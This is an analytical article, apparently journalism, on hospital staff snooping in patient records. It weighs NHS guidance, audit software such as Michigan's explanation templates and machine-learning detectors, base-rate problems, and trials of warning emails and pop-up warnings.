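But the log does not record the reason for each access. Matthews believes the consultants were gathering information about her. They might instead have been helping the trust prepare for criticism, which would not be treatment either. *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records*, by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that acts for the Nottingham trust, summarizes the July guidance. The guidance distinguishes direct care from complaints, legal defense and disciplinary work, and advises staff to check with their organization before using records for a new purpose. Matthews cannot tell from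 the log's 201 pages whether anyone checked. Oxford's trust is investigating, and says it will discipline any staff who had no legitimate reason for access.

She also cannot tell who some of the readers were, because on dozens of occasions since she began campaigning the log names only a shared account such as "secretaries" or "clerical workers". The trust did not confirm to the New Statesman how many people could use these accounts. The Finnish hospital's log had the same fault in the 1990s, and no patient or auditor can add the missing names afterwards.

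More than 30 families and individuals affected by NHS breaches have asked ministers for independent audits of access logs every three months, with public results, and for a confirmation step before staff open sensitive records. Independent audits would help patients who, unlike Matthews, have no reason to suspect snooping.

### The cost to people who look in order to learn

Doctors and nurses also open records for reasons other than treatment or curiosity. For example, an emergency doctor who sends a patient to a ward with a suspected stroke may check the record the next day to see whether the diagnosis was right. The National Data Guardian's *Using data in reflective practice to support safe care* calls this kind of learning vital for safe care and sets out when regulated professionals may open confidential records for it.

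The July guidance is stricter in tone. NHS England lists "professional curiosity" among the unlawful reasons for opening a record. Its *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* includes looking up former patients among its examples of unlawful access, unless there is a current, authorized and lawful reason. The emergency doctor may well have such a reason but, with dismissals in the news, has to be sure of it before opening the record.

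One of the 50 people Nottingham cleared had opened a victim's record to learn from it. The barrister found that they had done so in good faith and for very limited purposes. The trust nevertheless told the team concerned that clinicians should not open records for education if they had no part in the patient's care. That rule is reasonable because it still lets emergency doctors follow up on patients they treated, but it prevents clinicians from studying a colleague's unusual case in the patient's live record.

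The worry that staff may become too cautious is older than these cases. A 2013 government-backed review described a "culture of anxiety" about sharing information in the health service. In a 2020 survey by the National Data Guardian, staff found the law on sharing so complicated that they lacked the confidence to do what it allowed, and the office concluded that patients might be suffering as a result. Neither the review nor the survey concerned snooping audits, so they show only that unclear rules can put staff off using records lawfully.

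Hospitals could reduce the harm by giving clinicians a separate way to open records for learning, where they state their purpose and a supervisor can see it. This would protect honest staff, because their reason would already be on file if an auditor asked two years later. A snooper could still claim to be learning, as some of the employees in Vancouver did, but the supervisor would know whether there was anything to learn from the patient's case.

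## University of Michigan: software that looks for the reason behind each access

Nottingham University Hospitals once rejected an alert system because it returned too many results. In 2011 Fabbri and LeFevre, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan, took the opposite approach. Their software tries to explain the legitimate accesses, so that auditors need to read only the rest. An access log does not record the reason for each access, but the hospital often has it in its other records. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointments table has a row with both their names, which explains why Dave opened her record.

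They tested this on a week's log from CareWeb, the EHR system of the University of Michigan Health System, and could explain over 94% of the accesses. A single, rather broad template accounts for most of that figure, and the remaining 6% is still far too many accesses for people to read. The method looks more useful for the narrower job of sorting the names in one patient's log.

### A path from the patient to the user

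An explanation template is a database query that links a user to a patient through a recorded event. It starts from the patient in a line of the log, passes through one or more tables, and has to end at the user in the same line. The simplest one uses the appointments table:

```
SELECT log.line, log.patient, log.user, appointments.date
FROM   log, appointments
WHERE  log.patient = appointments.patient
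  AND  appointments.doctor = log.user
```

For each access, the database looks for appointments between the patient and the person who opened the record. If it finds one, the software can fill in a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dave on January 1." The same four-line query works for every doctor and patient.

Suppose Dave also opens the record of Bob, whose appointment was with Dr. Mike. The appointment template doesn't explain this access, but a longer one does. It links Bob to his appointment, the appointment to Mike, Mike to the pediatrics department, and the department to Dave, who also works there. A query that found only that Bob had an appointment with somebody would not count as an explanation, because it doesn't connect Bob to Dave and would justify access by anyone in the hospital.

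An explanation either holds or doesn't, and the software assigns it no probability. Fabbri and LeFevre wanted patients to be able to read the explanations in their own logs. An auditor can also check one quickly, for example by looking up the appointment it cites.

Another template joins the log to itself. It explains an access if the same user has opened the same patient's record before.

### Finding templates and working groups

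A hospital database has too many tables for one administrator to think of every legitimate route through them, so the software proposes templates:

1. It starts at the log's patient column and lists the tables that it can join to that column, such as appointments.
2. It lengthens each path one join at a time and counts the share of accesses in the log that still match.
3. It drops any path that matches fewer than 1% of them. This loses nothing that could qualify later, because a further join never adds matches.
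4. When a path reaches the log's user column, it saves the path as a template.
5. An administrator reads the saved templates and discards any that make no sense.

The software produced 277 templates from six days of accesses, few enough for a person to read. They included every template that Fabbri and LeFevre had written by hand, except one for visits that was too rare. An administrator has to read them because the software only finds common patterns, and a common pattern can still be improper.

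Templates of this kind miss most nurses. Schedulers usually book an appointment with the doctor, so the appointments table doesn't lead to the nurse who works beside him. Department lists didn't close the gap, because the hospital gave nurses and doctors different department codes. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the log to infer who works with whom. If $n_p$ users opened the record of patient $p$, that patient adds $1/n_p^2$ to the connection between any two of them. The connection between users $u$ and $v$ is the sum over all the patients whose records both opened:

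$$W(u,v) = \sum_{p} \frac{1}{n_p^2}.$$

Their small example has four patients and four users, numbered 0 to 3:

| Patient | Users who opened the record | Added to each pair's connection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 1/9 |
| B | 0, 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1, 2 | 1/4 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1/4 |

Users 0 and 2 share patients A and B, so their connection is 1/9 + 1/4, or 0.36. Users 1 and 2 have the same connection. Users 0 and 1 share only A (0.11), users 2 and 3 share only D (0.25), and users 0 and 3 share no patients. A clustering algorithm, which looks for groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them, puts users 0, 1 and 2 together.

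The algorithm found 33 large groups in the Michigan log and divided them into smaller ones. One evidently consisted of cancer center staff. Another consisted of psychiatric staff and included medical students on a psychiatric rotation that week. The software can therefore keep up with trainees who change departments, if somebody reruns it often.

Because the groups come from the access log, snooping could in principle create them. The formula mostly prevents this because a record adds less to the connection between two employees when more people have opened it. At HagaZiekenhuis in The Hague, 197 employees opened the file of one television star. That file would add 1/38,809 to the connection between any two of them, about 1/9,700 of what a record opened by only those two would add.

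### What makes up the 94%

The week's log held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Fabbri and LeFevre first matched it against about 51,000 appointments, 3,000 visits and 76,000 documents. Many of the accesses they couldn't explain came from departments such as radiology, pathology and pharmacy, whose staff rarely have appointments but work from requests in the database. They then added about 45,000 laboratory, 242,000 medication and 17,000 radiology records.

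Four handwritten templates (appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses) explained 90% of all accesses. The log contained about 500,000 distinct pairs of user and patient, so about 4 million of the 4.5 million accesses, or 89%, came from someone returning to a record they had already opened that week. The repeat template explains all of these by definition. The other three templates explained about 11% of the 500,000 first accesses, which adds only about one percentage point to the total:

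$$0.89 + 0.11 \times 0.11 \approx 0.90.$$

Working groups raised the total to over 94% on the seventh day, which Fabbri and LeFevre had kept back for testing.

The repeat template explains an employee's return to a record even if the first access was improper. Lawanda Jackson opened Farrah Fawcett's records at UCLA more often than Fawcett's own doctors did, and the template would have explained every access after her first. An auditor would still have seen that first access as a single unexplained line, but not the number of visits that made her stand out. The template also explains the access when a nurse who treated a patient in March reads the chart in June out of curiosity.

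Fabbri and LeFevre acknowledge that first accesses are the harder and more interesting test, and they reported results for them separately:

| Templates | Share of first accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Handwritten, for appointments, visits and documents | 11% |
| Mined, with paths of length two | 34% |
| Mined, length three, usually combining two kinds of event | 51% |
| Mined, length four, using working groups | 73% |

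The first row covers the whole week, and the other rows cover the seventh day. Some of the gap comes from missing data. About a quarter of the first accesses were to the records of patients with no entries in the appointment, visit or document tables, perhaps because their appointments fell outside the weeks the data covered.

The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology, the paging service and the nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital. These people had ordinary work to do, but the data didn't link them to the patients. In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), the same researchers proposed using the patient's diagnosis as another way to make the link.

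### The test against random accesses

A template that is too broad is no use, because it will explain snooping too. Fabbri and LeFevre had no confirmed cases of snooping to test this with, so they made a fake log with as many accesses as the real one, each pairing a random user with a random patient. They mixed the two logs and measured precision as the share of explained accesses that were real.

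Precision was about 93% with appointments, visits, documents and the largest working groups. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered it to 66%. More records explain more real accesses, but they also connect more people to each patient.

If $R$ is the share of real accesses that the templates explain and $F$ the share of random ones, then with equal numbers of both

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{R+F}, \qquad F = R\,\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

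Taking $R$ as 73% and precision as 66% gives $F \approx 38\%$. This estimate is rough, because the 73% came from groups of every size and the 66% from the largest groups only, but it suggests that the fuller system would have wrongly found a reason for more than a third of accesses that had none.

Snoopers don't choose patients at random, so the software may find a reason for their accesses more easily than for random ones. Someone in the news who has just gone through an emergency department, an operating room and a ward has far more recorded events than average, and each event links them to a working group of staff. The mined templates also ignore dates. In Nottingham, a doctor on an acute medicine shift opened the victims' files six days after they had died. If the software had grouped him with the emergency staff, it would have explained all three accesses.

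On the other hand, when an employee looks up an ex-wife at a clinic across town, the access looks much like a random pairing of employee and patient, and the software would probably leave it unexplained. Nobody knows which kind of snooping is more common. A better test would have volunteers look up the kinds of patients snoopers choose, such as neighbors and colleagues who have consented.

### 270,000 unexplained accesses a week

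If the seventh day was typical, the 6% that the software could not explain comes to 270,000 accesses a week. What an auditor would find among them depends on the base rate, the share of all accesses that are in fact illegitimate, which nobody has measured. Suppose it is 1 in 100,000. Then 45 of the week's accesses are snooping, and even if the templates explain none of those 45, only one unexplained access in 6,000 is snooping. Other assumptions change the result in proportion:

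| Assumed base rate | Snooping accesses in the week | Best case among the unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 450 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 or 5 | 1 in 60,000 |

The true figures would be worse, because the average user opened the same patient's record nine times in the week, counting each click. If snoopers click around as much as everyone else, 45 snooping accesses amount to five people each looking at one patient. The repeat template explains all but each person's first click, which leaves five snooping accesses in 270,000.

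Reviewing every access at half an hour each would take 135,000 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 3,000 people in a hospital system with 12,000 users. Even at one minute each, it would take about 112 people working full time.

This problem affects every method that sorts through a whole log. If a method flags a share $r$ of the snooping and a share $f$ of the legitimate accesses, and the base rate is $b$, then the share of flags that are correct is

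$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

If $b$, the share of accesses that are snooping, is 1 in 100,000, even a method that catches all the snooping would have to flag fewer than 1 in 11,000 legitimate accesses for one flag in ten to be right. Fabbri and LeFevre's software leaves about 1 in 17 accesses unexplained.

The sum looks quite different for a targeted audit, where the base rate is much higher. In Nottingham, 98 staff had opened the files of the three people who died, and by February 2026 the trust had cleared 59 of them. Here is what would happen if the software did as well there as it did on the Michigan test, and if the other 39 were all snooping:

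| | Staff | Explained by software | Left for interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 59 | 43 | 16 |
| Snooping | 39 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 98 | 58 | 40 |

The trust would have interviewed 40 people instead of 98, and 60% of those 40 would have been snooping. But the software would have wrongly cleared 15 snoopers, perhaps more given how many records an emergency patient's care generates. A hospital might reasonably use the explanations to decide whom to interview first, while still interviewing everyone eventually.

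### Looking for unusual users

Also in 2011, Chen and Malin published a method for finding unusual users. According to Fabbri and LeFevre, it uses a real hospital's log to find users who open similar sets of records, then measures how far each user departs from the others. It can single out someone whose individual accesses all look normal but whose overall pattern is unusual.

This works well for catching someone like the holder of the stolen login at Memorial Healthcare System, who went through 80,000 people's records. It works much less well for a nurse who does her job properly all year but opens one celebrity's chart, because that chart hardly changes her pattern. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore chose to judge each access separately. They also point out that an auditor can't tell from an unusualness score what was wrong.

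### Training software on privacy officers' judgments

Some researchers did obtain examples of snooping. Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, collected two months of access logs and other data and described each access with 26 features that they thought might indicate snooping. Privacy officers labeled selected accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, to predict those labels from the features.

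On 1,291 labeled accesses, the area under the curve was 0.91 for logistic regression and 0.95 for the support vector machine. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen suspicious access higher than a randomly chosen appropriate one. The more convincing test used 58 violations that the hospitals had already confirmed. Logistic regression detected 76% of them and the support vector machine 79%, while a simpler baseline detected none.

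These are the best numbers in this literature because the violations were real. They don't show how many legitimate accesses the classifiers would flag in a full log, which is what an auditor would most want to know. The hospitals had also found the 58 cases without the classifiers, so the test gives little evidence of whether the classifiers can detect the kinds of snooping that nobody notices.

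Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, continued this work with logs from two Boston hospitals. They borrowed a technique that websites use to recommend films. A website predicts how much you will like a film from your past ratings and those of people like you, and Menon and colleagues predict how likely it is that a particular user's access to a particular patient's record is a violation. Their score for an access $a$ by user $u$ to patient $p$ is

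$$\hat{y}(a) = f\left(w^{T}\phi(a) + \alpha_u^{T}\beta_p + \gamma_u + \delta_p + \mu\right).$$

The first term weighs the known features of the access, such as whether the two people share a last name. The second measures the match between hidden traits of the user and the patient, which the software learns from past cases. The terms $\gamma_u$ and $\delta_p$ account for users who often snoop and patients who often attract snoopers. The constant $\mu$ sets the baseline, and $f$ turns the sum into a score. The best version reached an area under the curve of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for ordinary logistic regression.

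Menon and colleagues could not test their main idea on this data because of how the officers had labeled it. The officers had picked suspicious people and then labeled a sample of each person's accesses. Every user in the data therefore had either only violations or none, so software given users' identities would have scored perfectly by memorizing names. The researchers had to remove the identities and keep only broad groups of similar users and patients.

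The researchers could use individual identities in a second dataset, from Amazon, of about a million labelled file accesses by its staff. Their method did much better there than ordinary classifiers, with an area under the curve of 0.92 against 0.77. But the labels show whether Amazon allowed or denied each access, whereas hospital snoopers already have permission to open the records.

### Why verified labels are scarce

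The Boston logs contained 34.1 million accesses, and the security officers labelled 1,504 of them, fewer than one in 20,000. Each label could take several phone calls and e-mails, an interview with the employee's supervisor and a search of several systems, so officers can rarely investigate more than a few hundred cases in a review period. Menon and colleagues also found that officers tended to label the conspicuous cases, which may not resemble the rest.

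About one labelled access in eight was a violation, so results on the labelled data look much better than they would on a whole log. Take an invented classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accesses:

| | Violations | Legitimate accesses | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston's labelled accesses | 188 | 1,316 | 169 | 13 | 93% |
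| Michigan's week, at 1 in 100,000 | 45 | 4.5 million | 40 or 41 | 45,000 | about 0.1% |

Checking a random sample of accesses, instead of the ones officers select, would take a lot of staff time. If 1 in 100,000 accesses is snooping, a hospital would have to check 300,000 random accesses to expect three cases, which would take 150,000 hours at half an hour each. Hospitals therefore don't know the base rate of snooping, and without it they can't work out how many of a product's alerts will be false.

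Labels are scarce for the other approaches too. Menon and colleagues note that neither Fabbri and LeFevre nor Chen and Malin used labelled accesses, so neither team could report how well its method detected real violations.

The classifiers still found real snoopers. Towards the end of the study by Boxwala and colleagues, the hospitals investigated people the software had flagged. They warned and retrained several, and one faced dismissal. Some staff had not known they were forbidden to open relatives' records, so the hospitals ran an education campaign.

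Menon and colleagues found that the security officers cared less about a further gain in accuracy than the researchers did. The officers liked a chart of which groups of users were risky with which groups of patients. It showed, for example, that accesses to the records of patients dead for more than a year were very often improper. A hospital needs only a search to use that finding.

### Rules about neighbors and colleagues

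Most hospitals that automate their checks use audit rules, such as one that raises an alert when an employee opens a co-worker's record. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) observe in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that these rules seem logical but that hardly anyone had studied whether they work. Using a week's log of 8 million accesses, they ranked the rules by risk and checked how many of the flagged accesses had an ordinary clinical reason. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of them.

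That is a much smaller share than Michigan's 94%, partly because it rests on five reasons rather than 277 templates. It is also more useful, because it covers accesses that an auditor might otherwise have to read. An access can be improper even if it has an explanation, or proper without one, so the study doesn't establish how many of the alerts were right.

Rules leave far fewer accesses to review than explanation templates do. The Vanderbilt data that Yan and colleagues used had about 26,000 alerts in 10 million accesses, or 0.26%. If 1 in 100,000 accesses were snooping, that log would contain 100 cases, so at best one alert in 260 would be correct. Removing the 16% to 43% of alerts that have a simple explanation would improve this to between one in 220 and one in 150.

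Those odds hold only if the rules catch every case, which they surely don't. A rule about neighbors catches only neighbors, and no rule catches a snooper whom the hospital's data can't connect with the patient. Imprivata (2015), a company that sells monitoring software, gives the example of snooping that involves an ex-girlfriend. It also argues that hospitals check less than 1% of accesses. The company has an interest in saying so, but the Vanderbilt figures agree.

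### The software that hospitals run

Hospitals have used such systems for years. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that links personnel data with the EHR system's activity reports to catch snooping on VIPs and on people an employee is likely to know. UConn Health's *FairWarning FAQ for Managers* (2021) describes FairWarning, the product that Nottingham turned down, which looks for the same kind of snooping as well as unusual amounts of printing and repeated failed logins. When it flags someone, that person's manager hears about it. A manager knows who was on shift and what they were doing, which saves the privacy office a lot of work, but a manager short of nurses may be too ready to accept an excuse.

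Neither hospital's description includes a measurement of how well the software works. The vendor Bluesight claims in *How to Monitor EHR Access Patterns for HIPAA Compliance* that combining rules with models of behavior will minimize false positives, and that its product, PrivacyPro, scores and ranks alerts so that the riskiest come first. Ranking is sensible, because an auditor with time for 20 alerts needs only the top 20 to be worth investigating. A hospital would have to investigate those alerts to find out whether they are.

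Researchers outside these companies mostly work with simulated data. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) found 18 relevant studies among 130 articles, then tested classifiers on simulated logs. The best precision was 0.655 in one setup and 0.998 in another.

Tests on real audit logs were still rare in 2026. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, explains that hospitals can seldom share real logs because of privacy and liability. The study used 500 simulated sessions, 99 of them designed to be anomalous. Simple rules found all 99 with a precision of about 0.85, which implies 17 or 18 false alarms among the 401 normal sessions, or about 4%. In a log where 1 access in 100,000 was snooping, only about 1 in 4,400 of the rules'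 alerts would be correct. Real snoopers would also be harder to catch than anomalies designed by a researcher. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, a paper on a type of neural network that learns what normal access looks like, also describes tests on real audit logs as rare.

Tests on real data can also mislead. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports that a support vector machine correctly classified about 99% of pre-labelled accesses from a British hospital. If 1 in 100,000 accesses were illegitimate, a program that called every access legitimate would be right 99.999% of the time without catching anyone.

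## The 2018 trial of warning emails

When monitoring software finds a snooper, one cheap response is to email the employee the same night. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reported a trial in which repeat snooping almost disappeared among employees who got such an email. The effect is far too large to be chance, though the way the hospital measured it raises some doubt about the result. The trial also can't show whether emails prevent first-time snooping, because every employee in it had already snooped.

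### What the hospital did and found

The trial ran from January 1 to July 31, 2018, at a large academic medical center that Jiang and colleagues do not name. Its monitoring system flagged 444 employees, all professional medical staff, who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. It disciplined everyone it had identified, but only after the trial ended.

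MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, includes a sample of the email. In it, the hospital named the patient and the date and told the employee that it had found no clear work reason for the access. It said the privacy office was investigating a potential breach and asked the employee to answer a list of questions within five days. Because the email opened an investigation, a general reminder of the rules might well be less effective.

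Jiang and colleagues counted further unauthorized accesses by the same people until the end of July:

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who snooped again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average accesses per employee, counting the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

If the emailed employees had reoffended at the same rate as the others, about 88 of them would have snooped again. Only four did, so the email apparently prevented about 84 of the 88. This is where the figure of 95% comes from:

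$$1 - \frac{4/219}{90/225} = 1 - \frac{0.018}{0.40} \approx 0.95.$$

Since 60% of the people who got no email didn't look again either, the 95% figure does not mean that the email changed the behavior of 95% of those who got it. The hospital sent about 2.6 emails for each person it stopped from looking again, which is still very cheap.

Secondary reports often get these numbers wrong. CLEAR's *Research*, a news item for professional regulators, gives 4% as the share of emailed employees who reoffended, when in fact four employees did. HIPAA Journal reported 444 instances of snooping, but 444 is the number of employees.

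### How far to trust the result

Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but also write that the hospital selected the 219 people it emailed at random, and the trial is registered as randomized. This matters because a manager who chose whom to email might have picked the people least likely to look again. If the selection was random and the email had no effect, about 46 of the 94 repeat offenders should have been in the emailed group, and the chance of finding four or fewer there is far below one in a billion. Jiang and colleagues do not compare the two groups by job or by relationship to the patient, so readers can't check how similar they were.

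One of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, according to Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*. Protenus was also the trial's registered sponsor. The other two authors, both university researchers, received the data without employees' or patients' identities, so they probably couldn't check how the hospital had chosen whom to email. On its page, the company advertises the email as 95% effective in reducing unauthorized access, and mentions only in the next sentence that the trial was about repeat offenses.

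The trial's registration can't show that the researchers chose their outcome before they saw the results, because its text describes the trial in the past tense. Decentrialz's copy of the registration, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, dates the last update to February 23, 2022, seven weeks before the paper came out. The registered outcome was violations within 12 weeks of the first one, but Jiang and colleagues counted everything up to July 31. At least 56 of the 326 repeat violations came too late for the registered outcome. Leaving them out makes little difference, since the average for employees who got no email would still be close to 2.2.

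The paragraph on statistics contains a sentence from a different study, describing a test to compare the unreimbursed Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Bai, Zare and Hyman (2022) had used an almost identical sentence two months earlier in *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals*, and Ge Bai is an author of both papers. This is presumably a copying error. It doesn't affect the counts, from which anyone can recalculate the averages, but it suggests that neither the authors nor the journal checked the paper very carefully.

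The measurement worries me more than any of this. The system that flagged the 444 employees also counted their repeat accesses, and it could have missed or excluded some in the emailed group for several reasons:

- An employee who knew the privacy office was watching could have looked again under a colleague's login, as Lawanda Jackson did at UCLA with her supervisor's password.
- The hospital allowed staff to open the records of relatives and friends with prior written authorization, and the email pointed out that none was in place. A nurse who had been following her mother's test results could then have obtained it, and her later accesses would no longer have been violations. That is a good outcome, but it isn't deterrence.
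- The privacy office may have filed later accesses to the same patient's record under the open investigation instead of counting them as new violations. None of the four repeats in the emailed group came within 20 days of the first access, whereas 88 of the 326 in the other group came within 10. This is what one would see if an open case hid repeats, but also if employees under investigation were simply being careful.

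Employees who got no email may also have heard about the emails from colleagues and stopped snooping, which would make the effect seem smaller than it was. A second trial with an independent count of accesses could settle most of these questions, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Whom the email deterred

The trial measured only specific deterrence, the effect on people already caught, and not general deterrence, the effect on everyone else. A hospital that adopted the emails might therefore have just as many first-time snoopers as before.

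The emails reduced improper accesses far more than they reduced the number of patients each employee snooped on. At the trial's rates, the 444 employees would have made about 452 improper accesses if the hospital had emailed all of them, 58% fewer than the 1,087 expected if it had emailed none. Employees who got no email made 326 repeat accesses, but only 13 involved a different patient, so they looked at an average of at most 1.06 patients each. The emailed employees looked at one patient each, so the emails reduced the number of patients per employee by only about 5%.

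Opening the same patient's record again still does harm, because a patient under treatment keeps getting new results and notes, but much of the damage is done the first time. Warning emails would presumably prevent more harm among people who look up one acquaintance after another, as some snoopers in Nova Scotia did.

A hospital also has to send the email quickly. If the employees who got no email are typical, 27% of repeat accesses come within 10 days, so a hospital that took 10 days to write could prevent at most 73% of them. After 90 days, only 17% would be left to prevent. The true figure is probably higher, because only people flagged before May had 90 days left in the trial. An email sent after a delay as long as Nottingham's 20 months would probably come too late to prevent much.

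Because the hospital withheld discipline, the trial can't show whether punishment adds anything. The emailed employees had every reason to expect punishment, but for up to seven months none of them saw it happen. Being noticed and facing a possible investigation seems to have been enough to stop nearly all of them. For some, the email may just have clarified the rules, which some staff in the study by Boxwala and colleagues had not known.

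An email to all staff is a weaker measure, and at UCLA three people snooped soon after one.

### Does monitoring deter people nobody has caught?

Some of the best evidence on general deterrence comes from other workplaces. *Cleaning House* covers 392 restaurants at five firms that installed software to detect employee theft. The firms installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those that did not. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because workers changed their behavior rather than because the firms replaced them. But restaurant theft is probably repeated and somewhat planned, while a nurse may look up a celebrity's record once on impulse.

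Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how much a call center monitored its employees' calls to test whether employees were "rational cheaters", who cheat whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost. A significant fraction behaved roughly that way, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the monitoring rate at all, and this was related to how they felt their employer treated them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, callers with below-median attitudes toward the company logged 79% more bad calls.

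If hospital staff are similar, more auditing would deter some people but make no difference to employees who would never snoop or to those who would snoop however likely they were to be caught. Nobody knows how many people in a hospital auditing could deter.

For *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) surveyed 303 employees of a large medical center in Taiwan. Those who thought punishment for breaking the privacy policy was more certain, or more severe, also expressed a stronger intention to comply. This is weak evidence about snooping because the study relied only on a questionnaire. It went only to departments willing to take part, and employees rated statements such as "I intend to continue complying with EMR privacy policy in the future", with which few snoopers would openly disagree.

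Kuo and colleagues also cite a review of deterrence research that found the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, especially for white-collar offenses. If this holds for snooping, hospitals would gain more from catching a larger share of snoopers than from dismissing the few they catch. The email trial is consistent with that view, but it did not compare the effects of certainty and severity.

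### Warning people before the record opens

A hospital can also warn people before they see a record. Attestation notices do this, but they are usually the same for everyone, and several snoopers in British Columbia clicked through them. Yan and colleagues asked whether an auditor with time for only a few investigations could do better by choosing when to warn.

In this version of the game between auditor and snooper, whenever an access triggers an alert, the system either opens the record as usual or first displays a warning such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" If the user turns back, neither side gains or loses anything. At the end of the day, the auditor investigates some of the alerts. Warnings are useful because the chance of an audit can be higher after a warning than without one.

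Here is an example with the payoffs that Yan and colleagues took from an expert for one type of alert, when an employee opens the record of someone with the same last name. The units are arbitrary. A snooper gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. The auditor loses 400 by missing a snooper and gains 100 by catching one. A snooper should therefore stay away if the chance of an audit is above

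$$\frac{400}{400 + 2000} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Suppose there are 200 such alerts a day (the average at Vanderbilt was 197) and the auditor can investigate 20. Without warnings, the chance of an audit is 10%, and the snooper can expect to gain

$$0.1 \times (-2000) + 0.9 \times 400 = 160,$$

so he looks. Warning on all 200 alerts changes nothing, because the chance of an audit is still 10%.

Now suppose the system warns 120 of the 200 users, chosen at random, and the auditor uses all 20 investigations on them. Each warned user then has exactly a 1 in 6 chance of being audited. At those odds a snooper has nothing to gain by going ahead, and is assumed to turn back. The 80 unwarned users face no audit, so a snooper among them can look at records without risk.

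| Policy | Chance of an audit after a warning | Chance that the snooper opens the record | Auditor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | none given | 100% | −350 |
| Warn on all 200 alerts | 10% | 100% | −350 |
| Warn on 120, audit only those | 16.7% | 40% | −160 |

With the same 20 investigations, the auditor now turns away 60% of snoopers. It would catch none, however, because snoopers who get a warning leave, and every investigation would be of an honest employee who went ahead after the warning. A hospital that judged its privacy office by the number of snoopers it caught would conclude that the new policy had failed.

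A snooper could get around the warnings by turning back at each one and trying again until the record opens without a warning, because a user who gets no warning can infer that nobody will check. Yan and colleagues respond that the log would show the earlier attempt, and they set aside 1% or 5% of the auditor's time for people who come back after a warning. This should work against a snooper who keeps using his own account, but not against one who borrows a colleague's after a warning.

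### What warnings cost honest staff

Most people who get a warning have a good reason to open the record, and some of them will give up anyway. At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who saw a warning over three months turned back. Yan and colleagues treat them all as honest people whom the warning scared away, because snoopers are rare. Some were probably snoopers, in which case the warning worked, and others may have clicked on the wrong patient, but the log doesn't show which.

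In the example, 120 warnings a day would make about 22 people turn back. If the hospital loses 1 unit each time, the auditor's payoff falls from −160 to about −182, still much better than −350. The advantage disappears at a loss of about 8.5 units per person, one forty-seventh of the loss from missing a snooper. A hospital might well put the loss at least that high when a doctor gives up on a chart she needs.

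The calculation also favors warnings because it assumes a snooper every day. If one came every 30 days, the hospital would still lose 22 accesses a day but would benefit from the warnings only once a month, and the break-even cost would fall to about 0.3 units.

Yan and colleagues tested their method on the logs of 15 working days with all seven of their alert types, about 460 alerts a day. They compared the auditor's expected payoff with that of an equally well-planned auditor who gave no warnings:

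| Investigations per day | Gain if each abandoned access costs 1 | Gain if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 7% |
| 50 | 47% | 36% |
| 70 | 77% | 69% |

These figures are for a 1% reserve. The gains are largest for auditors who already have the most time, since each investigation supports several credible warnings. The percentages measure improvement in a payoff whose units an expert estimated, so a gain of 77% does not mean 77% fewer snoopers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single, perfectly rational attacker.

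### People who ignore warnings

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar policy on people. Volunteers recruited online played employees trying to steal data from their company's computers. On each turn they chose one of six computers, two of which were monitored. They always saw a warning if the computer they chose was monitored, and saw the same warning about half the time if it wasn't. Players earned points for a successful theft, lost points if they were caught, and received 2 cents per point.

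A perfectly rational player would have withdrawn at every warning and attacked on 33% of turns. The 98 people who saw warnings attacked on 79% of turns, compared with 98% in a group of 96 who saw none. If players always attacked when there was no warning, they must have ignored about 69% of the warnings. Telling a third group how often the warnings were bluffs made no significant difference.

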